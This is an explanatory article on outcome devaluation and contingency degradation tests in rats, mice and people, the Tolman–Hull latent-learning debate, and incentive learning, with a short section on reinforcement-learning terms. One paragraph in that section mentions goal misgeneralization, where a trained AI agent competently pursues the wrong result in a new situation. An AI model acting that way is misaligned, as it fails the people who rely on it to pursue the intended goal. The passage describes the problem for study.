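# Outcome devaluation tests of goal-directed and habitual control in animals and reinforcement learners

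## What the test is meant to separate

An outcome devaluation test shows whether an animal, a person or an artificial agent performs an action to get its outcome. The experimenter trains the agent to earn an outcome, such as a food pellet, makes that outcome worth less without letting the agent repeat the action, and then checks whether the agent still performs it. The review *Place vs. Response Learning* traces the test to the 1980s, when psychologists first used it with rats that pressed levers for food. It is now the usual way to tell a goal-directed action from a habit. In this literature, an action is goal-directed if it depends on knowing which outcome it produces and on what that outcome is now worth, and habitual if the situation in which the agent learned it triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

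Watching someone act is seldom enough to tell whether the action is goal-directed or habitual. People seem to eat popcorn at the cinema because they like it, and in a pilot survey for *The Pull of the Past* (2011), by Neal, Wood and colleagues, 17 of 22 people said that it tastes good, or something close to that. The researchers then gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn, either an hour old or a week old, and showed them fifteen minutes of film trailers. Everyone disliked the stale popcorn, including those who said they often ate popcorn at the cinema. People who rarely ate it there ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. People with a strong habit ate about 63% of the box either way. (Their estimated gap of about 10 points was not statistically significant, but this does not show that there was no gap.) Another 60 people received the same popcorn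 in a meeting room, where they watched music videos instead of trailers. There, even those with a strong cinema habit ate about 23 points less of the stale popcorn.

An action can look purposeful yet continue after its result has become unpleasant. The popcorn study is not a clean devaluation test, however, because people tasted the popcorn as they ate. This makes the habitual eaters' persistence more striking, but the occasional eaters may have stopped only because each bad mouthful put them off the next. To show that someone acts for the sake of an outcome, an experimenter has to see them change their behavior before the outcome arrives.

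### Two explanations of a rewarded action

Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a tray, and the rat presses more and more often over the next hour. Either of two quite different kinds of learning would produce that increase.

The older explanation goes back to the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull. In Thorndike's "law of effect", a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus (here the box and the lever) and the response the animal has just made, so the stimulus triggers that response more readily. Hull gave the idea a formal theory in which reward strengthens the link by reducing a drive such as hunger. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, place both men in a tradition that treated much of behaviour as sensory inputs linked to movement outputs. In this account, the link holds no record of what the reward was, so the rat can press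 the lever without expecting food.

The other explanation is that the rat presses because it has learned that pressing produces pellets and it currently wants one. If it lacked either the knowledge or the desire, it would have no reason to press.

Two explanations fit the rising curve of lever presses equally well: reward strengthens a stimulus-response link, or the rat learns that pressing produces a pellet. They predict different behavior if the pellet becomes disgusting to the rat away from the lever. That experience leaves a stimulus-response link as strong as it was after the last rewarded press, so a rat relying on the link should press as before. A rat that knows what pressing produces can combine that knowledge with its new distaste and press less the first time it returns to the lever, without further practice.

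The form of a movement also does not show whether it is goal-directed or habitual. In a plus-shaped maze, a rat might learn to start from the south arm and turn right to find food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it from the north. If the rat heads east, it has learned a place; if it turns right again, into the west arm, it has learned a turn. Researchers traditionally counted the learned turn as a stimulus-response habit. But the rat may still be turning right to get the food, and might refuse to run if the food made it ill. *Place vs. Response Learning* therefore suggests that experimenters add devaluation to maze tasks to check whether the running is habitual.

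The two explanations are compatible. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, describe a model in which training forms both kinds of link. Expectation and desire drive the action at first, and with repetition the stimulus can take over. Both can operate within a single trip. For example, a driver sets off meaning to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work, but the familiar car and road trigger the usual drive, and the driver arrives at work with the clothes still on the back seat.

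### The four steps

The test turns the disagreement about the disgusting pellet into a procedure:

1. Train the agent to perform an action that earns an outcome.
2. Lower the worth of the outcome in a setting where the agent cannot perform the action.
3. Let the agent act again in an extinction test, in which the action no longer produces the outcome.
4. Compare the result with what the agent does when some other outcome, or the same outcome in a control group, has changed in worth instead or not at all.

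Turner and Balleine's experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) shows what the first three steps are for. They trained 20 rats in a box with two levers. One combination of sound and light meant that pressing the left lever would produce food, another that pressing the right lever would, and the food was the same sucrose pellets in both cases. Pressing the signalled lever produced a pellet only at random intervals, which averaged 15 seconds at first and 30 later. Such training commonly uses intermittent rewards because, as Watson and colleagues point out, animals used to a reward for every press give up quickly when the rewards stop, which would leave too few presses to measure in the third step.

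To devalue the pellets, the experimenters moved each rat to an empty cage and gave it half an hour with a pile of them. They then injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which makes them sick, and the other half with a harmless salt solution. After three days of this, the poisoned rats ate far fewer pellets, which showed that the pellets had lost their value. The change of cage matters because if the rats had pressed, eaten and then become sick, both explanations would predict less pressing, since a bad result can weaken a stimulus-response link just as a good result strengthens it.

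The extinction test guards against the same confusion at the end of the experiment. When no pellets were delivered, the poisoned rats pressed about as much as the others. Turner and Balleine then ran a second test in which pressing delivered pellets again. The two groups still pressed alike in the opening interval, before any pellet had arrived, but the poisoned rats pressed much less after that. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test would have seen a clear effect of devaluation and might have called the rats goal-directed, even though they cut back only after encountering the pellets again.

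During an extinction test, animals notice that the action no longer produces the outcome and gradually stop performing it, whether or not they still want the outcome. The difference in responding for wanted and unwanted outcomes therefore tends to shrink as the test goes on. Watson and colleagues warn that the number of minutes analysed can affect whether behaviour is judged goal-directed or habitual.

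The comparison in the fourth step is needed because an animal may press less when it is full, drowsy or unwell, whatever outcome it was working for. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a way to control for fullness. The mice had learned to press for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. They were given 45 minutes to drink that flavour before one test and a different flavour before another. Animals tire of a food they have just had plenty of, so the first drink devalued what the lever had earned, while the second filled the mice up without doing so. The mice drank similar amounts each time, so general fullness cannot explain why those with only limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. A control group injected with salt water, such as Turner and Balleine used, rules out the effects of injection and handling, but not those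 of having been ill.

A selective drop in pressing is positive evidence that the agent knew what the action produced. A failure to drop is only a null result, and Turner and Balleine object to inferring a habit directly from it. The animal might be confused, or its goal-directed control might be impaired without a habit having replaced it. Watson and colleagues add that the animal might not have learned the task yet, or might be trying things out because the rewards have stopped, and that many animal studies are too small to detect a modest difference.

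Turner and Balleine sought better evidence of habit by using two signals, each matched to a different lever. In extinction, their rats ignored the devaluation but still pressed the lever that matched the current signal far more than the other one, which a merely confused rat would not do. In a second experiment, one signal meant reward on every occasion and the other on only half of them. Devaluation reduced pressing under the unreliable signal but not under the reliable one. These results are better evidence for a stimulus-response link than insensitivity alone because they show a particular stimulus controlling a particular response.

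### When the action stops being the cause

Devaluation changes how much the agent wants the outcome. A companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as attractive as ever and changes whether the action causes it. The experimenter usually does this by handing out the outcome for free. A simple measure of the contingency is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

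When the two probabilities are equal, $\Delta P$ is zero and acting gains the agent nothing. In extinction, by contrast, the outcome stops altogether. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, found a way to set both probabilities directly. In each second of a session, 57 thirsty rats had one probability of receiving water if they pressed and another if they did not, so the contingency did not depend on how fast a rat pressed.

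A later procedure, in *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model*, adds a control outcome. Rats worked on two levers in separate sessions, one for chocolate pellets and one for grain pellets. Presses still earned pellets as before, but each second without a press now also had a 5% chance of delivering a free pellet, which was the same flavour in both sessions. In the retraining just before, each press had earned a pellet about 5% of the time, so a rat working for the free flavour did about as well by waiting a second as by pressing once in that second. The other flavour still had to be earned by pressing. Free food interrupts pressing and fills the rat up in both sessions, so a drop in pressing only on the lever for the free flavour suggests that the rat knows which pellets depend on its presses. *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action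 control* describes a cruder version with mice, in which one group received pellets at random times regardless of responding, while a second group kept the original arrangement.

Using both devaluation and contingency degradation helps to distinguish goal-directed actions from Pavlovian responses. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event signals another, as a dog learns that a bell means food, without learning that anything it does produces the food. According to Smith and Graybiel, Pavlovian responses tend to change when the food loses its worth, and they are generally insensitive to whether the animal's own behaviour causes the food. For example, a rat may be drawn to a lever because the lever has come to signal pellets, and bump it down. If the pellets are then made disgusting, the attraction fades, and the rat passes the devaluation test without knowing that pressing does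 anything. Contingency degradation can reveal that the rat lacks this knowledge. Watson and colleagues note that most research on habits in this tradition nevertheless relies on devaluation alone.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well from rewards. Researchers use its terms to compare animals with machines, and *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines them formally. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as facing a lever with the food tray empty. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and *transition probabilities* are how likely the action is to lead to each possible next state. A *reward* is a number for how good it is to arrive in a given state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of choosing each action in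 each state.

*Value* is the total reward the agent can expect from some point onwards, with later rewards counting for less. For taking action $a$ in state $s$, and following the policy after that, it is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Say that pressing puts a pellet in the tray, which is worth nothing in itself, and that going to the tray and eating is worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of pressing is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

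Devaluation changes the reward for eating but not the transition probabilities. If eating is now worth 0, the true value of pressing is also 0. An agent that computes values from what it knows of transitions and rewards (a model-based learner) can work this out at once, while one that only stores the value of 0.9 from past experience (a model-free learner) first has to press and receive the lower reward. Contingency degradation instead changes the transition probabilities until waiting leads to a pellet as often as pressing does, while eating is still worth 1.

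Like the rat at the lever, a trained AI agent that reliably reaches some result may have that result as a goal, or may only have learned a response that happens to lead there. *Intentional policy graphs*, which proposes a method for explaining artificial agents' behavior, treats a desire ascribed to an agent as an observer's hypothesis that needs verification. Good performance in training cannot verify it, because the agent may competently pursue the wrong result in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

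## Rats that learned a maze before it held food

Psychologists were arguing over the two explanations of a rewarded action, mostly in studies of rats in mazes, about fifty years before the devaluation test took its present form. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, held that a rat exploring a maze learns where each part leads, such as which alley goes to a corner and which corner goes to the food box. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes these links as associations between one stimulus and another, which Tolman thought the rat combines into an expectation about the whole layout. He caricatured the rival account, in a description repeated in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, as a rat responding more and more "helplessly" to a succession of stimuli that trigger its running and turning.

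The two accounts differ on how much a rat learns when it finds nothing at the end of the maze. It should learn very little if learning means that reward strengthens responses. If the rat is learning the layout, it may learn a good deal but have no reason to show it.

### Food on the eleventh day

Tolman's student Hugh Blodgett tested whether rats learn a maze before it holds food in *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats* (1929). He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points, each with one alley that led on and one dead end. A control group always found food in the end box. A second group found the box empty for the first six days, and a third group for the first two; these rats ate later, away from the maze. Both groups kept entering dead ends while the box was empty, but after they found food in it, their errors dropped steeply,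 almost to the control group's level. Blodgett called what they had learned beforehand latent learning, learning that does not show in behaviour until a reward or a need makes it useful.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). Their maze had fourteen T-shaped units, with doors to stop the rats from turning back. Some rats found food at the end every day, some never did, and a switched group found it only from day 11 onwards. The always-fed rats improved steadily, while the never-fed rats improved a little and then levelled off. The switched rats performed much like the never-fed rats through day 11, when they made roughly seven errors before finding food there for the first time. On day 12 they made roughly three. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data,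 points out that one meal had brought them level with the rats that had been fed there every day.

The speed of that drop is hard to explain if animals learn only from reward. The always-fed rats had needed many rewarded runs to reach the same level, while the switched rats had had only one. They made about seven wrong turns on that run, and the meal followed those as well as the right ones. If reward strengthens whatever the animal has just done, it is not obvious how one meal could separate the right turns from the wrong ones overnight. But if the rats already knew which alleys were dead ends, the meal only had to give them a reason to avoid those alleys.

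The effect does not always appear. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl published *A Failure to Find the Blodgett Effect* in 1951. What the rats experience before the food arrives also matters. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment in which Karn and Munn compared five groups of rats. Some only got used to being confined, while others explored the maze for five days, with each trial ending when they reached the empty spot where food would later appear. These differences significantly affected how the rats learned once food was added. Doors do not seem to be essential, since researchers have observed latent learning with and without them.

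Adding food on day 11 revalued the end box upwards, whereas devaluation lowers an outcome's value. But the rats discovered the food by running the maze, so the run itself was also rewarded. John Seward avoided this problem in *An Experimental Analysis of Latent Learning* (1949). He let rats explore a T-maze with two different-looking end boxes and no food in either, then placed each rat directly into one of the boxes and fed it there. Back at the start, a large majority turned towards the box where they had just eaten, although no turn had ever earned them food. A stimulus-response link that only a rewarded turn can strengthen does not explain that choice.

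### Walking past food on a full stomach

Another way to separate learning from reward is to put food in the maze while the rat does not want it. Kenneth Spence, a leading stimulus-response theorist, and Ronald Lippitt did this at Iowa. They used a Y-shaped maze with water in the right arm and food in the left. The rats ate and drank their fill before each session, and the experimenters made sure the rats visited both arms equally often. After a week of this, Spence and Lippitt made half of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse.

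This experiment is close to a modern revaluation test. The layout stays the same, the rat's needs change outside the maze, and the rat makes its first choice before getting any new reward. Greater general arousal might make a rat run faster, but it would not send hungry rats one way and thirsty rats the other.

In *An Experimental Test of the Sign-Gestalt Theory of Trial and Error Learning* (1946), Spence and Lippitt changed the design slightly and got the opposite result. Their rats were thirsty during training. They drank at the end of one arm and found food, which they did not want, at the end of the other. When the experimenters then made them hungry instead of thirsty, the rats kept going to the water.

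Tolman's supporters answered that a very thirsty animal does not attend to food. That may well be true, but if every failure can be put down to inattention, the theory predicts much less than it seemed to. Rats in the second experiment, unlike those in the first, also had a well-rewarded habit of turning towards the water, so a rat with both kinds of learning might behave this way. Later work on incentive learning (learning what an outcome is worth in a given state of need by consuming it in that state) raises another possibility, that the rat knew where the food was but not what it was worth to a hungry animal.

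### Shock in the food compartment

Tolman also ran an experiment that lowered the value of the goal instead of raising it, and the result contradicted his view. He first described it in his 1932 book and discussed it again in *Sign-Gestalt or Conditioned Reflex?* (1933). *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien* (Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock, 2010) describes the procedure in detail. From a starting compartment, the rat entered a second one with two curtained exits. The white curtain opened onto an alley to the food compartment, and the black curtain opened onto a dead end where the rat got an electric shock. The rats learned to go through the white curtain.

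Tolman then placed the rats directly in the food compartment and shocked them there. He expected them to refuse to run when he next put them at the start, because the start and the white curtain were now signs of a dangerous place. But they ran exactly as before, through the white curtain and into the compartment where he had shocked them.

After retraining the rats, Tolman let them run through the white curtain on their own and shocked them when they arrived. They hesitated on the second run, and on the third none left the starting compartment. Their behaviour changed only once the shock had followed the run, as a stimulus-response theory predicts. Tolman accepted a conditioning explanation, because when he had carried the rats to the food compartment, the start and the curtain were absent and could not become linked with the pain.

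He may have given up too quickly. The rats' failure to change their behavior is a null result, and they may have had an expectation that the shocks did not contradict. Bouchekioua and colleagues suggest that the white curtain had become what later researchers call an occasion setter, a cue that signals what another cue means on that occasion. The compartment had always held food when a rat reached it through the white curtain, but gave shocks when the rat suddenly found itself there without passing the curtain. A rat that had learned both facts would run, and its experience would justify running. The same worry applies to any devaluation test in which the experimenter changes the outcome's worth in one setting and tests the action in another, because the animal has to treat the outcome as the same thing in both settings.

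Both camps soon produced the result Tolman had wanted. *Hull frente a Tolman* (Gondra, 2002) describes a meeting in New York in September 1934 at which Tolman and Neal Miller, a student of Clark Hull's, spoke one after the other. Tolman reported a T-maze experiment in which screens hid the food boxes. Once the rats had learned the shorter route, he carried them to the food box and shocked them. When he returned them to the start, most avoided that route.

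Miller, who was defending the conditioning theory, had also found the avoidance. He thought that Tolman's earlier rats had failed because their actions in the food compartment were not distinctive enough. His own rats had to climb into one device and turn sharply right to eat, and enter another and turn left to drink. They learned to run down an alley to the food device, and learned to use both devices away from the alley. Miller then shocked three rats while they ate and four while they were in the water device. The three shocked while eating ran much worse afterwards. The other four were a control, as the other flavour of Ensure was for the head-fixed mice, because they had also been shocked, but not at the outcome that the alley led to. Seven rats are very few, though, and the result would be weak evidence on its own.

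In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman fed rats equally often in both end boxes of a T-maze, so that reward favoured neither turn. They then shocked the rats in one of the boxes, without letting them run there. On the next run, most rats turned towards the other box. This design is better than Tolman's from 1933 because the rat has a choice. A rat that is merely frightened may refuse to run, but general fear gives it no reason to prefer one side.

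### Hidden rewards and small chewing movements

Stimulus-response theorists had two main replies to these experiments.

Defenders of the habit account could say that the unrewarded rats had been getting rewards all along. Rats are confined and handled in a maze experiment, and *Tell me why* says that getting out of the maze was a small reward for Tolman and Honzik's never-fed group. That group's slight improvement fits this suggestion. The rats that were fed later might therefore have formed weak habits of turning the right way during the first ten days, and the food might only have made them act on those habits.

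Hull's theory can express this exactly. In his *Principles of Behavior* (1943), how strongly an animal tends to respond depends on habit strength and drive. That is not enough here, because Tolman and Honzik's switched rats were as hungry on day 10 as on day 12. But in his last book, *A Behavior System* (1952), Hull let the size of the reward multiply the tendency as well. If we leave out his other terms,

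$$E = D \times K \times H,$$

where $E$ is the tendency to respond, $D$ the drive, $K$ the incentive that the reward provides and $H$ the strength of the habit. Suppose that after ten days the habit strength is 0.6 for the right turn and 0.4 for the dead end, that $D$ is 1, and that release from the maze gives a $K$ of only 0.1. The two tendencies are then 0.06 and 0.04. Hull assumed that such tendencies fluctuate at random from moment to moment, so with a gap of 0.02 the rat will often go wrong. If the meal raises $K$ to 1, the gap grows to 0.2 and most of the errors disappear, although neither habit has changed.

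I think this reply explains the day-11 result taken alone, but it makes a large concession. The theory now separates what a rat has learned from what it does, which is the distinction Tolman's experiments were meant to establish. Gondra thinks Tolman's criticisms helped push Hull towards it. The equation also fails to explain Spence and Lippitt's first experiment, because a single number for incentive cannot account for a hungry rat going left and a thirsty one going right.

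To explain that without assuming that the rat thinks about food, the stimulus-response theorists needed their other reply, which Hull had worked out by 1931 and Miller used in New York. A rat chews when it eats. Through conditioning, the alleys it passes on the way to the food begin to set off a small part of that response, such as a slight jaw movement. Hull called this a fractional anticipatory goal response. The rat can feel the movement, and the feeling is a stimulus to which other responses can become attached. If the experimenter shocks the rat while it eats, the feeling of chewing becomes linked to pain. When the rat is put back at the start, it makes its small chewing movements, which now cause fear, and it stops.

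Honzik and Tolman (1936) objected that nobody could see these movements, and that Hull could not assume they existed just because nothing ruled them out. They also had new data from four groups of rats shocked in the food box. Rats with a full view of the surroundings responded correctly 53% of the time, those with a small screen in the way 40%, and those with a larger screen 29%. Rats with no view failed on every trial. Honzik and Tolman argued that if sensations inside the body had guided the rats, they should have done better behind the screens, because these sensations should stand out more clearly when there is less to see, as they do for a person walking in the dark.

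That is a fair point against Hull, but the same figures are also hard to explain on Tolman's account. A rat that can see the dangerous box may just keep away from it, so only the rats with no view of the box had to remember where the path led, and those rats failed.

More seriously, the anticipatory response explains behaviour only by having the same properties as an expectation. The alley triggers it before the food arrives, it differs between outcomes, and changing an outcome's value changes what it makes the rat do. Tolman would have said the same of an expectation of food. By then, the two sides disagreed more about whether it was a physical movement, such as a twitch of the jaw, than about what it did. In 1938, Tolman complained that diagrams like Hull's could account for practically any behaviour, though he admitted that they had nearly convinced him.

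In *A Critical Review of Latent Learning and Related Experiments* (1951), Donald Thistlethwaite sorted the studies by design and judged that, on the whole, they supported latent learning. He found the results least consistent in animals that passed food while strongly thirsty, or water while strongly hungry. Howard Kendler and Irving Maltzman, who both favoured stimulus-response theory, published objections the following year. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard, whom Gondra quotes, later wrote that the experiments had settled the dispute in Tolman's favour.

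Many textbooks overstate the evidence. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, checked 48 introductory textbooks and found persistent errors, including the claim that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and the claim that no behavioural theory could explain the results. It is hard to see how a maze experiment could prove the first claim, because anything that keeps a rat moving through the maze might count as a small reward. Ritchie (1964), one of Tolman's collaborators, credits him more modestly in the memoir *Edward Chace Tolman* with exposing the ambiguities in the belief that learning requires reward.

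### Maps, or chains of predictions

In a 1948 paper, Tolman called the rat's knowledge of a maze a "cognitive map", the name most people now use. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that the common reading of that paper as Tolman's break with behaviourism projects later psychology onto it.

The evidence that rats form a map of a maze is weaker than the evidence for latent learning. The best-known evidence for a map comes from the sunburst maze experiment, which Tolman, Ritchie and Donald Kalish described in 1946. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked the route and offered eighteen paths that fanned out in different directions. About 36% of the rats took the path that pointed almost straight at the food's former location, far more than took any other. But a lamp hung near the food, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. *A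 historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* reports that several later studies failed to replicate the result, and that some researchers have proposed dropping the idea that mammals form such maps.

Another of Tolman and Honzik's experiments, from *"Insight" in Rats* (1930), has held up better. Three paths led to food, and the short and middle ones joined before the end. When the rats ran down the short path and found a barrier beyond the join, they went back and took the long path, though the middle one was normally their next choice. They seemed to grasp that the barrier closed the middle path too. The food keeps its value but the path that leads to it changes, so later researchers would call this a transition revaluation. In 1991, Ciancia found serious flaws in the method and contradictory descriptions of the maze. But Bouchekioua and colleagues point out that Dove and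 Thompson had already corrected the worst of the flaws in 1943 and obtained the same result.

Bouchekioua and colleagues do not think the rat needs a map to do this. In sensory preconditioning, a procedure from 1939, an animal learns that one neutral event predicts another, and then that the second predicts something unpleasant. It then reacts to the first event too, although nothing bad has ever followed it. In the same way, the middle path predicts the shared stretch and the shared stretch now predicts a barrier, so the rat avoids the middle path. They take this to cast doubt on Tolman's cognitive account. It does count against the idea that the rat has an inner picture of the room, but a rat that joins the two predictions still knows something about where the path leads, and a devaluation test requires only that knowledge. *Cognitive versus stimulus–response theories of learning* (Holland,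 2008) returns to six distinctions that Spence drew between the two kinds of theory. Spence had good reason to separate them, since a rat can know about outcomes without having a map.

### Knowing where the food is

Latent learning is good evidence that a rat can learn where things are before it has any use for them, and that it can use this knowledge when its needs or the contents of a box change. It is weaker evidence than Tolman's language suggests that the rat acts with a purpose. A rat in a maze cannot turn left without also approaching whatever is on the left. The Pavlovian attraction that can draw a rat to a lever could therefore lead it to pass Seward's test, and Tolman and Gleitman's, even if it did not know that turning brings it food.

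A rat can also know something about a maze without that knowledge controlling its behaviour. For ten days, the rats that Tolman and Honzik later switched to a food reward knew far more about the maze than their running showed, and Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats may have known where the food was and still turned towards the water. These experiments also test rats early, often on the first run after the change. A rat that avoids dead ends on day 12 because it expects food might make the same turns out of habit after hundreds more runs.

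## Lever pressing after the food was made aversive

Unlike turning in a maze, pressing a lever does not bring a rat closer to the food, which drops into a tray elsewhere in the box. The experimenter can also remove the lever while changing the food's value to the rat. Cambridge psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used this arrangement in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981), which became the model for most later devaluation tests.

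### One food earned, the other free

Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one kind by pressing the lever and received the other whatever they did. After training, the experimenters used lithium chloride to make some rats sick after eating the earned food and the others sick after eating the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, recall that it took several pairings of food and illness to build up the aversion.

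The rats then returned to the lever for an extinction test. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

The free food makes this a better comparison than one between sick rats and healthy ones. Every rat had eaten both foods, had been ill, and now had a food it did not want. The groups differed only in whether that food was the one that pressing produced. If illness had just left the rats weak or wary, both groups should have pressed less.

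Adams and Dickinson finished with a reacquisition test, in which pressing produced the food again. The rats with an aversion to that food would not press for it, which confirmed that it no longer worked as a reward. This check is most useful when an extinction test finds no effect, because it shows whether the devaluation failed or the rats kept pressing despite it. The reacquisition test has to come after the extinction test, as it did in Turner and Balleine's experiment.

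The procedure has changed little since. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, the rats had a ten-minute extinction test the day after their last injection and a fifteen-minute rewarded test the day after that.

### Why earlier rats kept pressing

Psychologists had tried this before 1981 and found no effect. In 1975, Eric Holman trained rats to press a lever for a saccharin solution and then gave them an aversion to it. The rats refused to drink the solution, but in extinction they pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. Adams reported a similar result in 1980. These results fit stimulus-response theory, because the rats seemed to press without regard to the outcome.

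One likely reason is the reward schedule. Holman used an interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. A rat that presses twice as fast earns hardly any more, so it experiences only a weak link between how much it presses and how much it earns. Smith and Graybiel note that this kind of schedule can make pressing insensitive to the outcome's value even without long training. Long training may have the same effect.

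However, the schedule cannot be the whole explanation. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) also trained rats on interval schedules, and after four half-hour sessions the rats' pressing still depended on the outcome's value to them.

How an experimenter creates the aversion may also matter. A rat that learns in its home cage that a food makes it ill may not expect the food to do so in the training box, much as Tolman's rats may have thought the food compartment dangerous only when someone carried them there. The number of times the food is paired with illness could matter too. From the second pairing onwards, Adams and Dickinson's rats tasted a food that had already made them sick, so they could find out that they now disliked it. Later experiments, described at the end of this section, suggest that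 rats sometimes need to discover this before they will press less.

### The pull of the lever

The most serious objection to Adams and Dickinson's conclusion is that their rats may not have known that pressing produced pellets. The lever may have attracted them only as a Pavlovian signal for pellets. Once the pellets had made a rat ill, it would have spent less time at the lever and so pressed less.

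In one version of this objection, the signal is the whole box. If the rat associates the box with food, being put there excites it, and the excitement makes it do everything more vigorously, including pressing. Making the food disgusting removes the excitement.

In *Postconditioning devaluation of a reinforcer affects instrumental responding* (1985), Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla addressed the second version by giving each rat two actions. The rats could press a lever or pull a chain in the same box, and one action earned food pellets while the other earned a sugar solution. They then paired one outcome with sickness and tested the rats in extinction. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that outcome and carried on with the other. The box had signalled both outcomes equally, so a loss of excitement about being there should have reduced both actions alike.

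This design does not rule out the first version, because the lever and the chain are different objects in different places. If the lever had come before pellets and the chain before sugar, a rat with an aversion to pellets might avoid the lever and end up at the chain.

To rule that out, Dickinson, Campos and colleagues (1996), in *Bidirectional instrumental conditioning*, had rats push a single lever to the left or to the right, with each direction producing a different food. When the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. Because both pushes used the same lever, its attraction could not have favoured one direction over the other.

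A sceptic could reply that pushing left feels different from pushing right, and that each feeling had become a signal for the food that push produced. Hull explained Tolman's results in a similar way, using small chewing movements. Both explanations have the same weakness, because the feeling or movement would do everything that an expectation of the food does.

### Feeding the rat instead of making it ill

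Dickinson, Campos and colleagues devalued the food by letting the rats eat as much of it as they wanted. Like the test on the head-fixed mice, this relies on sensory-specific satiety, an animal's loss of appetite for the particular food it has just eaten. In a typical version, a rat first learns two actions, each of which earns a different food. It then has unlimited access to one of the foods for an hour, and immediately afterwards it can choose between the actions in an extinction test.

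Satiety and sickness both devalue a particular food, but satiety wears off in hours, while an aversion can last for weeks. The satiety test must therefore follow the meal immediately, but the same animal can be tested again when full of the other food, as the mice were. A rat that has been poisoned cannot be compared with itself in this way, so taste-aversion experiments need either separate groups or a second outcome that stays pleasant. Sickness is the stronger treatment, since it can make a rat reject a food it used to like, whereas a rat full of pellets may still eat a few more.

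In the satiety procedure, a rat eats the food while its appetite for that food fades, so it learns directly that the food has become less attractive. A rat made sick by an injection may not learn this before the test, because the injection comes after the meal and a rat that gets only one may never taste the food again in that time.

Brain damage can impair how animals adjust their actions to satiety without impairing how they learn those actions. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Basolateral Amygdala on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine, Killcross and Dickinson (2003) damaged part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, in rats and then trained them to press a lever and pull a chain for two different foods. The damaged rats learned both actions as well as healthy rats did, and the difference appeared only when the experimenters let them eat their fill of one food. This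 affected the damaged rats' choice of action less than it affected the healthy rats' choice.

### Learning what a drink is worth

From the late 1980s onwards, Dickinson and his colleagues found that rats trained to press a lever for a drink when thirsty often do not press less when they are not thirsty. Hull's theory predicts that they would, because less drive means a weaker tendency to press, whatever the rat knows about the drink.

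In two papers that Lopez and colleagues summarise, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to perform two actions, one for a sugar solution and the other for dry food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them in extinction. A thirsty rat has more use for the solution than for dry pellets, but the rats preferred the action that had earned the solution only if they had previously consumed both outcomes while thirsty. The other rats performed both actions equally often.

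In 1992, Bernard Balleine found the same thing when he changed only how hungry the rats were. He trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then let some of them eat freely before an extinction test. Fed rats that had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach pressed as fast as rats that were still hungry. Fed rats pressed less if they had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before they first saw the lever. Balleine also trained rats while they were full and tested them while they were hungry. Hunger did not make them press more unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. *Animal emotion* points out that the foods were new to the rats, so those without this experience had never found out how good the food was to a hungry animal.

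Dickinson and Balleine call the missing step incentive learning. The first experiment in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, again found that reducing hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had eaten the pellets when less hungry.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether thirst works in the same way. They ran two experiments with 16 rats each, one with a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate solution and the other with sugar water made bitter with quinine, and combined the results. Before training, every rat alternated for six days between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half the rats drank the solution on their three thirsty days and half on their three days with free access to water. All the rats then learned to press for the solution while thirsty. After the last training session, half of each group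 received free access to water, and the next day all the rats had a half-hour extinction test. They then had another session in which pressing produced the solution again.

| When the rat first drank the solution | State at the test | Presses in last training session | Extinction test, as % of that session | Rewarded test, as % of that session |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 314 | 40% | 71% |
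| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 271 | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 293 | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 301 | 53% | 85% |

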